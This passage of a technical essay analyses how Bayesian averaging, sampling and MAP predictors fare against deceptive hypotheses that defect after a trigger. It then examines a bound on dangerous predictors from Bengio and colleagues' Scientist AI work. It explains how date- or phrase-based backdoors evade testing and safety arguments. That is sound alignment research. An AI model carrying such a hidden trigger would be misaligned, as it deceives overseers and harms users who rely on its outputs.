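The gap therefore measures how far one observation moves the weights. It is zero if the posterior has all its weight on one hypothesis, and small if the observation hardly distinguishes the hypotheses. It can be arbitrarily large when the observation almost eliminates a hypothesis that had noticeable weight, as happens at a defection.

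On the first step after the trigger in the running example, a sampled hypothesis has an expected loss of 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.069 nats, while the average loses 0.010. If the deceptive hypotheses gave the correct symbol a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss from sampling would rise to 0.21 nats. If they gave it zero probability, that loss would be infinite. The average would still lose 0.010 nats, because the honest hypotheses hold 99% of the weight and keep its forecast away from zero.

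*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) uses the term mixability gap for this kind of difference between the expected loss of a sampled hypothesis and the loss of the average. It splits the regret of a randomized learner into two parts. When a hypothesis is redrawn each round under log loss, the expected regret is the regret of the average, which is at most $\ln(1/w(h))$, plus the sum of the gaps, which has no upper bound.

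Averaging even a few draws reduces the gap. With two independent draws in the running example, both are deceptive once in 10,000 cases, and exactly one is deceptive in about 2% of cases. When exactly one is deceptive, the averaged forecast gives the correct symbol a probability of about one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The expected loss on the first step is then 0.014 nats, compared with 0.069 for a single draw. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that averaging any number of posterior draws gives an expected loss at least as high as that of the full average.

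### Repeated draws and deterministic hypotheses

If we count mistakes instead of nats, one bad forecast adds at most 1 to the loss, and drawing a new hypothesis at each step does well. Suppose every hypothesis predicts a single symbol with certainty, and one of them, with prior weight $w$, is always right. Let $m_t$ be the share of the surviving weight that predicts the wrong symbol at step $t$. A fresh draw then errs with probability $m_t$.

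When the learner sees the correct symbol, Bayes' rule removes that same share, so the surviving weight shrinks by a factor of $1-m_t$. It never falls below $w$, because the right hypothesis always survives:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-m_t)\ge w.$$

Since $m_t\le-\ln(1-m_t)$, the expected number of mistakes satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln(1-m_t)\;\le\;\ln\frac1w.$$

The learner is likely to err only when much of the weight is on wrong predictions, and the feedback then removes much of that weight. The middle expression is the total log loss of the posterior average, which gives the correct symbol a probability of $1-m_t$. The expected number of mistakes under repeated draws is therefore at most the average's total log loss in nats, so repeated draws have a bound too.

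With honest weight 0.01, the repeated draw makes at most 4.6 mistakes in expectation, whereas the weighted vote can make as many as six. But these worst cases arise in different situations. If deceptive hypotheses defect a few at a time, so that 1% of the surviving weight is wrong on each of 458 steps, the repeated draw makes about 4.6 mistakes on average and the vote makes none, because the wrong hypotheses never hold a majority of the weight.

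The learner can obtain the same bound without drawing a new hypothesis at every step. It can keep one hypothesis until that hypothesis makes a mistake, then draw a replacement from the updated posterior. A hypothesis that has survived so far has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the survivors, so the expected number of mistakes is the same. This requires the learner to notice mistakes and still be able to draw from the updated posterior.

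Updating does not make a first mistake less likely, though. A repeated draw gets every step right with probability $\prod(1-m_t)$, which is the total weight of the hypotheses that are right at every step. A single draw has the same probability of getting every step right, because it does so when it picks one of those hypotheses. The two predictors differ only after the first error.

Another drawback is that sampling may not save computation. Poland points out that a straightforward implementation that computes the whole posterior at each step is equally inefficient whether the learner then averages, samples or takes the most probable hypothesis. Repeated sampling saves work only where the learner can sample from the posterior without listing all the weights.

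### When the hypotheses are noisy

The mistake bound relies on wrong predictions transferring weight to the right hypothesis. If the true process is random, that may not happen, and Poland constructs an example where it never does.

Suppose the true process is a fair coin, and the fair-coin hypothesis holds 99% of the prior weight. The remaining 1% is split equally among $2^{1000}$ deterministic hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of a thousand tosses. At every toss, half of the surviving deterministic hypotheses predict heads and half predict tails, so the average over all hypotheses forecasts exactly 0.5, the true probability. After the toss, the half that predicted wrongly lose all their weight. The other half gave the outcome probability 1, twice what the average gave it, so their weights double. The deterministic hypotheses therefore still hold 1% in total, and the fair coin holds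 99%.

If a new hypothesis is drawn at every toss, each draw has a 1% chance of picking a deterministic one, which forecasts heads or tails with certainty. The squared Hellinger distance between that forecast and the true one is 0.59, so the expected total over the thousand tosses is 5.9. This total grows without limit as the sequence gets longer and more hypotheses are added, even though $\ln(1/w)$ stays at 0.01 and the average still makes no error.

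Whether this does harm depends on the decision. A learner that has to guess the toss is wrong half the time whatever its forecast. Suppose instead that it can decline to guess, with a loss of 0.3 for declining, 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. It declines when it forecasts a fair coin, but a falsely certain forecast makes it guess, for an expected loss of 0.5. The extra loss of 0.2 occurs on 1% of the steps and adds up to 2 over the thousand tosses.

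The total error is still finite under fairly mild conditions. Researchers already had such results for averaging and for MAP when *The Missing Consistency Theorem for Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) supplied the first ones for sampling. They require the realizable case and a prior with finite entropy, where the entropy

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_h w(h)\ln w(h)$$

measures how widely the weight is spread.

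The proof starts by relating sampling error to the entropy of the posterior. If the next observation were drawn from the average's forecast, the entropy would fall in expectation by at least the expected squared Hellinger distance between that forecast and the sampled hypothesis's. Summed over all steps, the expected squared distance would then be at most the initial entropy. But observations come from the true process $\mu$, and under $\mu$ the entropy can rise. For example, a wrong hypothesis can hold most of the weight and keep the entropy low until an observation refutes it. The entropy then rises if the remaining weight is spread over many hypotheses.

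Poland therefore replaces the entropy with what he calls the entropy potential, $\Pi$. This is the largest entropy that the weights could reach if one reduced the weights of the wrong hypotheses in any way, left the weight of $\mu$ alone, and rescaled everything to add up to 1. It never rises in expectation. If $D_t$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the draw's forecast and the average's at step $t$, then

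$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\,D_t\;\le\;(1+\Pi)\left[\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}+\ln(1+\mathcal H)\right].$$

Adding the average's own error gives a bound on the distance from the truth, of order $\Pi\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

With $N$ hypotheses, one can replace $\Pi$ in this formula with $\ln N$, the highest entropy that $N$ weights can have. For half a million equally weighted hypotheses, the limit on the draw's total squared distance from the average is then about 223, and the limit on its total squared distance from the truth is about 344. For the posterior average, the limit on total squared distance from the truth is 13.1.

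For infinite classes the result depends on the prior. The entropy potential never exceeds $\mathcal H/w(\mu)$, and Poland shows that both the potential and the actual error can come close to this bound. His example adds one misleading hypothesis to the coin tosses. Suppose this hypothesis has 99% of the prior weight and fails on the first step, which all the others predict correctly. The fair coin has 0.99%, and $2^{10000}$ deterministic hypotheses share the last 0.01%. After the misleading hypothesis fails, the fair coin has 99% of the weight and the deterministic hypotheses have 1%, as before, but now they last for 10,000 tosses. The total error is about 60 for the repeated draw and 1.8 for the average. In this family of examples, the repeated draw's error grows in proportion to $1/w(\mu)$ rather than to its logarithm.

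Priors with light tails avoid this. If one can list the hypotheses so that their weights fall off exponentially, or like a power $i^{-b}$ with $b>1$, then $\Pi$ is of order $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ and the whole bound is of order $(\ln(1/w(\mu)))^2$. Poland therefore recommends such priors for sampling. The usual prior over computer programs, however, has infinite entropy, which makes the bound infinite. Dividing each weight by the square of the program's length and rescaling makes the entropy finite.

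These results bound losses as well as distances. For any known loss between 0 and 1 per step, the repeated draw's extra loss compared with an ideal learner is at most of order $\Pi\ln(1/w(\mu))$ plus the square root of the product of that quantity and the ideal learner's own loss. Hutter's bound for the average has the same form, with $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ in place of $\Pi\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

### Taking the favourite instead

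The MAP predictor has a much weaker error bound than the average. In the realizable case, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves that the MAP predictor's expected total squared error is at most $21/w(\mu)$. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) obtains the same bound for regression and classification, and describes it as exponentially larger than the bound for the average. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a million, the bound is 13.8 for the average and 21 million for the MAP predictor.

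The order $1/w$ cannot be improved in general, as shown by an example in which false hypotheses match the true one and then diverge from it. There are 100 hypotheses, each with a prior weight of 1%. The true one always predicts the symbol 1. Each of the other 99 also predicts 1 at first, then switches permanently to 0 at a different step from 1 to 99. Poland and Hutter consider a version of MAP that finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol. On each of the first 99 steps, each symbol is predicted by at least one hypothesis that still has its full prior weight, so this predictor gives both symbols a probability of one half. Its total squared error is 49.5.

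The ordinary MAP predictor can do worse on the same example. If hypotheses that defect earlier have very slightly more prior weight, it always selects the hypothesis that is about to defect, so it errs on all 99 steps. The weighted vote errs only once, when only one defector and the true hypothesis remain. A repeated draw errs with probability 1/100 on the first step, 1/99 on the second and so on, for a total of 4.2 expected mistakes. A single draw makes 941 expected mistakes in the first thousand steps, because it has a 99% chance of picking a defector and never replaces it.

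Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, conclude from this example that the average may be superior to MAP in general. Their later paper gives another example with a total error of order $1/w$, a class of coins in which the true coin is fair and the others are biased by smaller and smaller amounts. The error per step soon becomes tiny but lingers for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They regard the example with the defectors as critical because its error per step stays large for a number of steps of order $1/w$.

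Under log loss, MAP has no finite bound even with two hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, and two hypotheses start with equal weight. One predicts tails with certainty, and the other gives heads and tails equal probability. Half the time the first toss is tails, and MAP then picks the hypothesis that gives heads zero probability. The second toss can still be heads, so its expected log loss is infinite.

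MAP also chooses the single hypothesis with the most weight, regardless of how much weight a group of hypotheses holds in total. If honest hypotheses held 99% of the weight but each held less than 1%, MAP would still choose a deceptive hypothesis that held 1%. Sampling picks each group with a probability equal to its total weight, so it would choose an honest hypothesis 99% of the time.

### Why expert advice has square-root regret

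Research on prediction with expert advice also studies learners that pick predictors at random, but its standard regret bounds grow with the square root of time because it uses a different loss and does not assume that one hypothesis is true.

The usual algorithm, called Hedge, weights each of $N$ predictors in proportion to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is its total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. It then draws one according to the weights. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* compares its expected loss with the mix loss, which is $-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_i e^{-\eta\ell_i}$ for predictors with weights $w_i$ and current losses $\ell_i$. The regret measured by the mix loss telescopes as it did for the posterior average and is at most $\ln N/\eta$. To this one must add the mixability gaps. For losses between 0 and 1, each gap is at most $\eta/8$, so

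$$\text{Regret}_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the learner slow to shift weight away from bad predictors, and a large one makes the gaps bigger. The best choice of $\eta$ gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln N}$ for $N$ predictors over $T$ steps. With 100 predictors, the bound is 152 after 10,000 steps and 1,517 after a million.

No method can avoid this growth. Suppose one predictor always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Any learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 tosses. The luckier of the two predictors makes about 40 fewer on average, and this gap grows like $\sqrt T$.

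For log loss with $\eta=1$, the mix loss is exactly the loss of the posterior average. A learner that averages therefore has no gap between its own loss and the mix loss, and its regret bound is just the constant $\ln N$. Ohn describes log loss as mixable, the technical term for this property. It requires the learner to output forecasts between those of its hypotheses, which a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time cannot do.

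The square root also disappears if one predictor never errs, because no other predictor can then beat it by luck. In that case, the repeated draw makes at most $\ln(1/w)$ expected mistakes. Unlike Bayesian learners, expert algorithms do not estimate probabilities, and Poland argues that estimating them improves performance in many practical cases.

### A single draw is never corrected

A learner that draws once and keeps the result has an expected regret equal to the average regret of the hypotheses it might have drawn. If $w$ denotes the weights at the time of the draw and $L_T(g)$ the total loss of hypothesis $g$ over the next $T$ steps,

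$$\mathbf E\,[\text{Regret}_T(h)]=\sum_g w(g)\,\bigl[L_T(g)-L_T(h)\bigr].$$

The weights in this formula are fixed over time. If hypotheses with a share $\epsilon$ of the weight each lose $c$ more per step than $h$, and the rest do as well as $h$, the expected regret is $\epsilon cT$. This grows linearly with the horizon $T$, however clear the evidence against the drawn hypothesis becomes.

In the running example, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $c$ is 6.9 nats and $T$ is 1,000, so the single draw's expected loss is 69 nats. The repeated draw's expected loss is 0.069 nats on the first step and 0.00007 on the second, because little weight is left on deceptive hypotheses by then. Its total over the 1,000 steps is about 0.07 nats.

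Comparing these numbers with the two versions of the average separates the effect of not averaging from the effect of not updating. The average loses 0.010 nats if it updates and 10 if it does not. Replacing it with a draw multiplies the loss by about seven in both cases, and this factor would be larger if the deceptive hypotheses were more confident in the wrong symbol. Not updating multiplies the loss by about a thousand, the number of steps, for both the average and the draw. Over a million steps, the repeated draw would still lose 0.069 nats, while the single draw would lose about 69,000.

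The loss of 69 nats is an average over two outcomes. The learner has a 99% chance of drawing an honest hypothesis and losing nothing, and a 1% chance of drawing a deceptive one and losing 6,908 nats. If it redraws at every step, it has the same 1% chance of a bad first step, but it then loses only 6.9 nats and almost certainly recovers on the next step.

Giving many users copies of the same draw doesn't change the expected loss, but it concentrates the harm in a rare event that affects all of them at once. If a million users each have a separate draw, about 10,000 of them get a deceptive hypothesis. If they all use copies of one draw, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets a deceptive hypothesis and a 1% chance that all of them do.

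Redrawing less often gives intermediate losses. In the running example, a learner that updates its weights on all the feedback but draws a new hypothesis only every hundred steps has an expected loss of 6.9 nats. Nearly all of that loss comes before the first redraw, because a hundred correct symbols leave almost no weight on deceptive hypotheses. The expected loss is therefore roughly 0.069 nats times the number of steps before the learner can replace its hypothesis.

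The table compares the four predictors. $w$ is the prior weight of the comparison hypothesis, or of the true hypothesis where the bound requires it. The last two columns give the expected log loss in nats over the thousand steps after the trigger, with the honest hypotheses grouped into one and the deceptive hypotheses into another.

| Predictor | Limit on the total | Conditions | Loss with 1% deceptive weight | Loss with 99% deceptive weight |
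|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | Regret of at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats | Any sequence, with feedback and updating at every step | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| Repeated draw | At most $\ln(1/w)$ expected mistakes if hypotheses are deterministic; squared Hellinger error of order $\Pi\ln(1/w)$ if they are noisy; no general limit on log loss | Realizable case, with feedback and updating; finite entropy if hypotheses are noisy | 0.069 | 7.5 |
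| MAP predictor | Squared error of at most $21/w$; no general limit on log loss | Realizable case, with feedback and updating | 0 | 6.9 |
| Single draw | None that holds for every horizon; expected regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps | Feedback makes no difference | 69 | 6,839 |

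## Where a single draw matches the average, and what can be guaranteed for it

A single draw does much worse than the posterior average when the score depends on the whole forecast and the average keeps learning from outside feedback. If the system samples its output at random, both produce the same distribution of outputs for one step, and for a whole sequence if the average treats its own outputs as evidence. The probability of drawing a dangerous hypothesis equals the total weight of the dangerous hypotheses, and this guarantee holds however long the system runs.

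### Sampling the output as well

A language model usually shows its user a word sampled from its probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose one learner samples its output this way from the posterior average, while another draws a hypothesis from the posterior and then samples an output from that hypothesis. The second learner draws $h$ and then outputs $x$ with probability $w_t(h)\,h(x\mid x_{<t})$. Summing this over all hypotheses gives exactly the average's probability for $x$, so no one could tell from a single output which method produced it.

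*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) recommends sampling one hypothesis when the sum over all of them is too large to compute. It identifies this method as Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose actions under uncertainty, in which the learner draws a hypothesis about the world and acts as if it were true.

In the coin example, both methods output heads with probability 0.74 after three heads. In the running example, both output the wrong symbol about 1% of the time on the first step after the trigger, but the draw's expected log loss on that step is about seven times the average's. Log loss scores the whole forecast, while a sampled output is only one symbol drawn from it. The average's advantage on that step therefore helps only a system that uses the forecast itself, for example by outputting the most probable symbol or by refusing to answer when hypotheses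 with too much of the weight disagree.

### When a system treats its own outputs as evidence

The equivalence extends to whole sequences. Suppose a learner samples a symbol from the average, appends it to the history, updates its weights as if the symbol were an observation, and repeats. As in the proof of the regret bound, the average's successive forecasts multiply to $\sum_h w(h)\,h(x_{1:T})$, which is therefore the probability that the learner generates $x_{1:T}$. A learner that draws one hypothesis at the start and samples every symbol from it generates the sequence with the same probability, so the two learners' outputs have the same distribution.

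In the running example, if the average happens to output the wrong symbol on the first step after the trigger, Bayes' rule eliminates every honest hypothesis, because they all gave that symbol probability zero. Only deceptive hypotheses are left, so the learner keeps defecting. If the average outputs the correct symbol instead, the deceptive weight falls from 1% to about 0.001%, even though nothing outside the learner has confirmed that the symbol was correct.

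The average's regret bound still holds on such a sequence, but it no longer limits harm, because it compares losses on whatever symbols arrive and here the learner produces those symbols. After a wrong output, the honest hypotheses have infinite loss, so the average's regret against them is as low as possible.

The table compares four learners that all sample their outputs, over the thousand steps after the trigger and with 1% deceptive weight.

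| Learner | Expected wrong outputs | Chance of at least one wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one hypothesis and samples every output from it | 10 | 1% |
| Samples from the average and updates on its own outputs | 10 | 1% |
| Samples from the average with fixed weights | 10 | 99.996% |
| Samples from the average and updates on the correct symbols | 0.01 | 1% |

Only outside feedback reduces the expected number of wrong outputs. Without it, a learner that keeps sampling from a fixed average almost certainly causes a catastrophe if one wrong output is enough, while a learner that draws a single hypothesis does so 1% of the time. The fixed average is safer if a catastrophe takes hundreds of wrong outputs in a row. A learner that outputs the most probable symbol instead of sampling avoids both problems here, because the honest hypotheses hold most of the probability.

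Most systems also receive outside input, such as a user's messages. This input breaks the equivalence only if the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. If an honest and a deceptive hypothesis assign the same probabilities to everything the user might type, those probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule. Only the learner's own outputs then change the weights, so the learner still behaves like a single draw.

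Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A learner has watched an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The learner must choose without knowing, so it opens each box half the time. If it then conditions on its choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that whichever box it opened holds the prize, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

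Their remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which they write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. For an action $a$ followed by an observation $o$, the two ways to update are

$$P(h\mid a,o)\propto w(h)\,h(a)\,h(o\mid a),\qquad P(h\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto w(h)\,h(o\mid a).$$

The second formula drops the factor $h(a)$, so the learner updates on the effects of its action but not on the fact that it chose the action. In the game, the chance of finding a prize therefore stays at one half until the box is open.

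The difference also appears with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The modelled expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each other lever 10% of the time. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each way of updating. When the learner conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up pulling mainly the best lever in all three.

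Three runs are only an illustration, but the learner's updates explain them. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each other lever 10%, so if the learner treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies that lever's weight by six relative to each other lever. If the lever doesn't pay out, the learner divides this relative weight by three. Even a failed pull therefore doubles the lever's relative weight.

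Ortega and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. The user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but a model that treats all text alike conditions on both. Later retraining on the model's own text confirms its biases. They expect the effect to be small where the outside input reveals the relevant hidden facts, and large where that input is ambiguous.

Dropping the factor for the learner's own actions is not enough, because the weights stay fixed without informative outside evidence. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method in which the learner acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This gives the learner the correct answer at every step, as the regret bound requires. Cohen and colleagues' imitator likewise updates only on the demonstrator's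 actions. Recordings alone cannot in general provide these answers, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the learner's different action. Ortega and colleagues consider training from recordings an open problem.

### Votes and draws on independent test examples

Much of the theory of classification has no sequence at all. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights stay fixed after training, and the question is how often each predictor errs. Here a majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as a random draw. Let $m$ be the share of the weight that gives the wrong answer on an example. A draw errs with probability $m$. The vote errs only if $m\ge\tfrac12$, counting ties as errors, and in that case $2m\ge1$. Taking the average over examples gives

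$$R_{\text{vote}}=P\bigl(m\ge\tfrac12\bigr)\;\le\;2\,\mathbf E[m]=2R_{\text{Gibbs}}.$$

The Gibbs error $R_{\text{Gibbs}}$ is the same whether the learner draws a fresh hypothesis for each example or keeps one for all of them, but keeping one makes the outcome more variable.

The factor-of-two bound can be far above the vote's actual error. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) describes an extreme case in which, on each example, the voters that are right hold slightly more than half of the weight. If their share is 51%, a single draw errs 49% of the time and the vote never errs, yet the bound only guarantees that the vote errs at most 98% of the time. This can happen only if the voters make their mistakes on different examples. Three equally weighted voters that are each wrong on a different third of the examples also give a perfect vote, while a single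 draw errs 33% of the time.

Voting does worse than a single draw when a majority errs together. If 60% of the weight defects on the same trigger, a draw errs 60% of the time and the vote errs every time. If 40% defects, the draw errs 40% of the time and the vote never does. Voting therefore protects only against deceptive hypotheses that hold a minority of the weight, whereas the risk from a draw rises smoothly with the deceptive weight.

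Germain and colleagues derive a better bound that takes into account how often the voters disagree. For voters that give yes-or-no answers, let $d$ be the probability that two independent draws disagree on an example. If $R_{\text{Gibbs}}$ is below one half, then

$$R_{\text{vote}}\;\le\;1-\frac{(1-2R_{\text{Gibbs}})^2}{1-2d}.$$

In the 51% case, $1-2R_{\text{Gibbs}}$ is 0.02 and $1-2d$ is 0.0004, so the bound is zero, which matches the perfect vote's error. Disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, but measuring it on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal deceptive hypotheses, because they agree with honest ones until the trigger appears.

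PAC-Bayesian theory directly bounds the Gibbs error on new examples, using the error on the training examples and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned weights and the prior weights. Theorists usually obtain a bound for the vote by doubling the bound for the draw. In the regret theory, by contrast, the average has the stronger guarantee, and theorists derive the draw's guarantee from it.

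However, the guarantee is only an average over draws, so *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* objects that it doesn't tell us how well any individual network will perform. Markov's inequality does give a weak guarantee for a single draw. If the Gibbs error is 1%, hypotheses that err more than 10% of the time can hold at most a tenth of the weight.

Neither bound helps with a trigger that is absent from the test distribution, and nor does the guarantee for frozen averages. A trigger with probability $p$ under that distribution adds at most $p$ to the error of any predictor, even if every hypothesis defects on it. If the trigger doesn't appear in a million independent test inputs, then $p$ is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But the trigger can be rare in testing and still have a frequency close to 1 in deployment, because an attacker can type a trigger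 phrase as often as they like, and if the trigger is a date, every input after that date contains it.

### The weight of the dangerous hypotheses

A different kind of guarantee covers every input at once. Call a hypothesis dangerous if it would cause some specified harm at any point during deployment, and let $D$ be the set of such hypotheses. Then

$$P(\text{the single draw is dangerous})=\sum_{h\in D}w(h),$$

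with the weights taken at the time of the draw. The expected loss of a single draw grows with the number of steps, but this probability doesn't. For a harm that can happen only once, such as the loss of control over a system, the probability may be the more useful quantity.

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the sum is small. Good behaviour in training leaves the ratio of deceptive to honest weight unchanged, so a guarantee has to come from the prior or, for a neural network, from how training selects one network among the possible ones.

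Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attempt such a guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of them work at or with LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Their proposed predictor takes a question in ordinary language and outputs the probability that the answer is yes. Training pushes these probabilities towards those of an ideal Bayesian posterior, which averages over causal models of the world. The trained network approximates this average, but it is still one draw from all the networks that training might have produced. The bound applies to that draw and doesn't assume that training samples from a Bayesian posterior.

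The training data for this predictor separate facts from communication. A verified measurement enters as a fact, while most other text enters as a record that a source made a claim. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. After deployment, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

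### A theorem about what training produces

The designers first specify a harmful event. Write $P$ for the ideal posterior, and measure risk in log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The risk that a predictor $q$ adds is

$$a(q)=\bigl[\operatorname{logit}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{deploy }q\text{ behind the guardrail})-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{never answer})\bigr]_+,$$

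where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if $a(q)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is $\ln 2$ and the harm has a background probability of one in a million, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises that probability above about two in a million. The ideal posterior does the judging, so a predictor counts as safe if the harm it causes is one that the available data give no reason to expect.

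The training loss measures how far a predictor is from the ideal posterior, and only a perfect match has zero loss. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands of equal width and ask what fraction of the predictors in each band are dangerous. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of networks at random initialization, before any training, and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps. Two quantities then enter the bound:

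- The sparsity term $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialization, $R=\sup_B\nu_0(D\mid B)$.
- The enrichment factor $C$ limits how much training can raise that fraction. For every band and every step, $\nu_t(D\mid B)\le C\,\nu_0(D\mid B)$.

Theorem 5.26 combines them:

$$\nu_t(D)=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(D\mid B)\;\le\;\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,C\,R=C\,R.$$

The equality splits the probability of a dangerous predictor by loss band. The inequality applies the definitions of $C$ and $R$, and the last step holds because the band probabilities add up to 1. If dangerous predictors make up at most one in $10^{12}$ of any band and training multiplies that fraction by at most a million, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by $10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

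The loss bands are necessary because training moves nearly all of the probability from high-loss networks to low-loss ones. The theorem allows this shift but restricts how far training can favour dangerous networks over others with about the same loss.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. The loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to deploy may depend only on a fixed dataset. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also stops developers from keeping the version whose forecasts came true most often after deployment, since a predictor can make its forecasts come true by influencing events. A predictor can still be trained to forecast the consequences of its own answers, using the interventions of Ortega and colleagues, as Bengio and colleagues do.

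The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio's intuition, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that predictors that pursue goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

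An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. Suppose that, within a band, a predictor can deviate from the ideal posterior in 10,000 directions, all equally likely, and that 100 of them matter for the harm. On average, those 100 directions account for 1% of the deviation's squared length. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 10%, the appendix's formula gives a fraction of dangerous predictors below about $10^{-313}$.

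### How much of this is proved

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the paper as a formal safety case. The theorem is correct and its proof is short, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is only algebra once one assumes the limit on enrichment. Most of the safety claim therefore depends on the other premises.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | Proved, given the limit on enrichment |
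| The ideal posterior treats alike any futures that the prior cannot tell apart | Proved |
| Training contains no signal from downstream consequences | Design requirement; its stricter formal version is hard to verify from behaviour |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued from the coordination that harm requires |
| Training doesn't greatly enrich them | Argued from the absence of a consequence signal |
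| The ideal posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed; developers must check it for each deployment |

The argument for rarity is weakest for the deceptive hypotheses of the running example. Ten thousand errors require ten thousand coincidences only if each error has a separate cause. A network with one hidden rule, such as "report low risk after a certain date", would make all of them, so the relevant fraction is the fraction of networks that contain the rule. Bengio and colleagues correctly note that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that $R$ stands for the actual fraction, whatever it is, but $R$ remains unknown for deceptive hypotheses, the case that matters most.

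Loss bands don't separate such a network from an honest one either. The loss is a weighted average over training questions, so a trigger with one billionth of the weight adds only about a billionth of its own loss, and the two networks fall in the same band. Bengio and colleagues do require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. Widespread errors about safety then raise the loss a lot, but a narrow trigger still adds very little. They also concede in an appendix that the geometric argument can fail if harmful deviations lie along directions in which the loss barely changes, as deviations limited to a rare trigger do.

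$R$ and $C$ play the role that the prior ratio of deceptive to honest weight played for a Bayesian learner. This is some progress, because they describe a training procedure that engineers can choose and study. But neither can be computed directly. Measuring $R$ at low losses is especially hard, because it requires sampling untrained networks that are already accurate, and a randomly initialized network almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

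The rarity argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or a few very large ones, so it offers little protection against a single output that gives away a password. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. The design starts from random weights instead of an existing language model, so we can infer little from the bound about systems that companies have already trained with human feedback.

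### Objections to the argument

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a capable predictor might learn to steer the world because a world it controls is easier to predict. They reply that training doesn't reward steering, since the dataset is fixed before the predictor answers any question. If developers later record the consequences of its answers, those records enter only a future run's dataset, as ordinary observations. This removes a direct incentive within one run, though it depends heavily on developers keeping the runs separate.

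Another objection is that a goal-directed process could arise inside the network by accident, even if training never rewards one, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* warned. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound doesn't depend on what causes the errors. An inner process must still produce a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgments to do harm, and such patterns are rare within a band. The strength of this answer depends on how accurate the estimate of $R$ is.

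Some predictions influence the events they predict. A published forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a forecast that the bank is sound can prevent it, so either forecast may come true once published. If the predictor chose between them, it would be choosing an outcome. The design gives this choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit, such as a rule to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

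Bengio and colleagues concede more on whether a network's answers reflect what it has represented internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their predictor can break its reasoning into statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, which makes a false conclusion harder to support. But representations that aren't expressed in language could still affect the output. Bengio and colleagues argue that the bound doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because hidden knowledge does harm only through the same coordinated errors.

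There is a simpler result for readers who reject the limit on enrichment. With unlimited computation, the predictor converges to the ideal posterior, so its added risk converges to the posterior's. That risk is acceptable if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. But the result assumes this convergence and guarantees nothing about a predictor whose training stops at a finite point.

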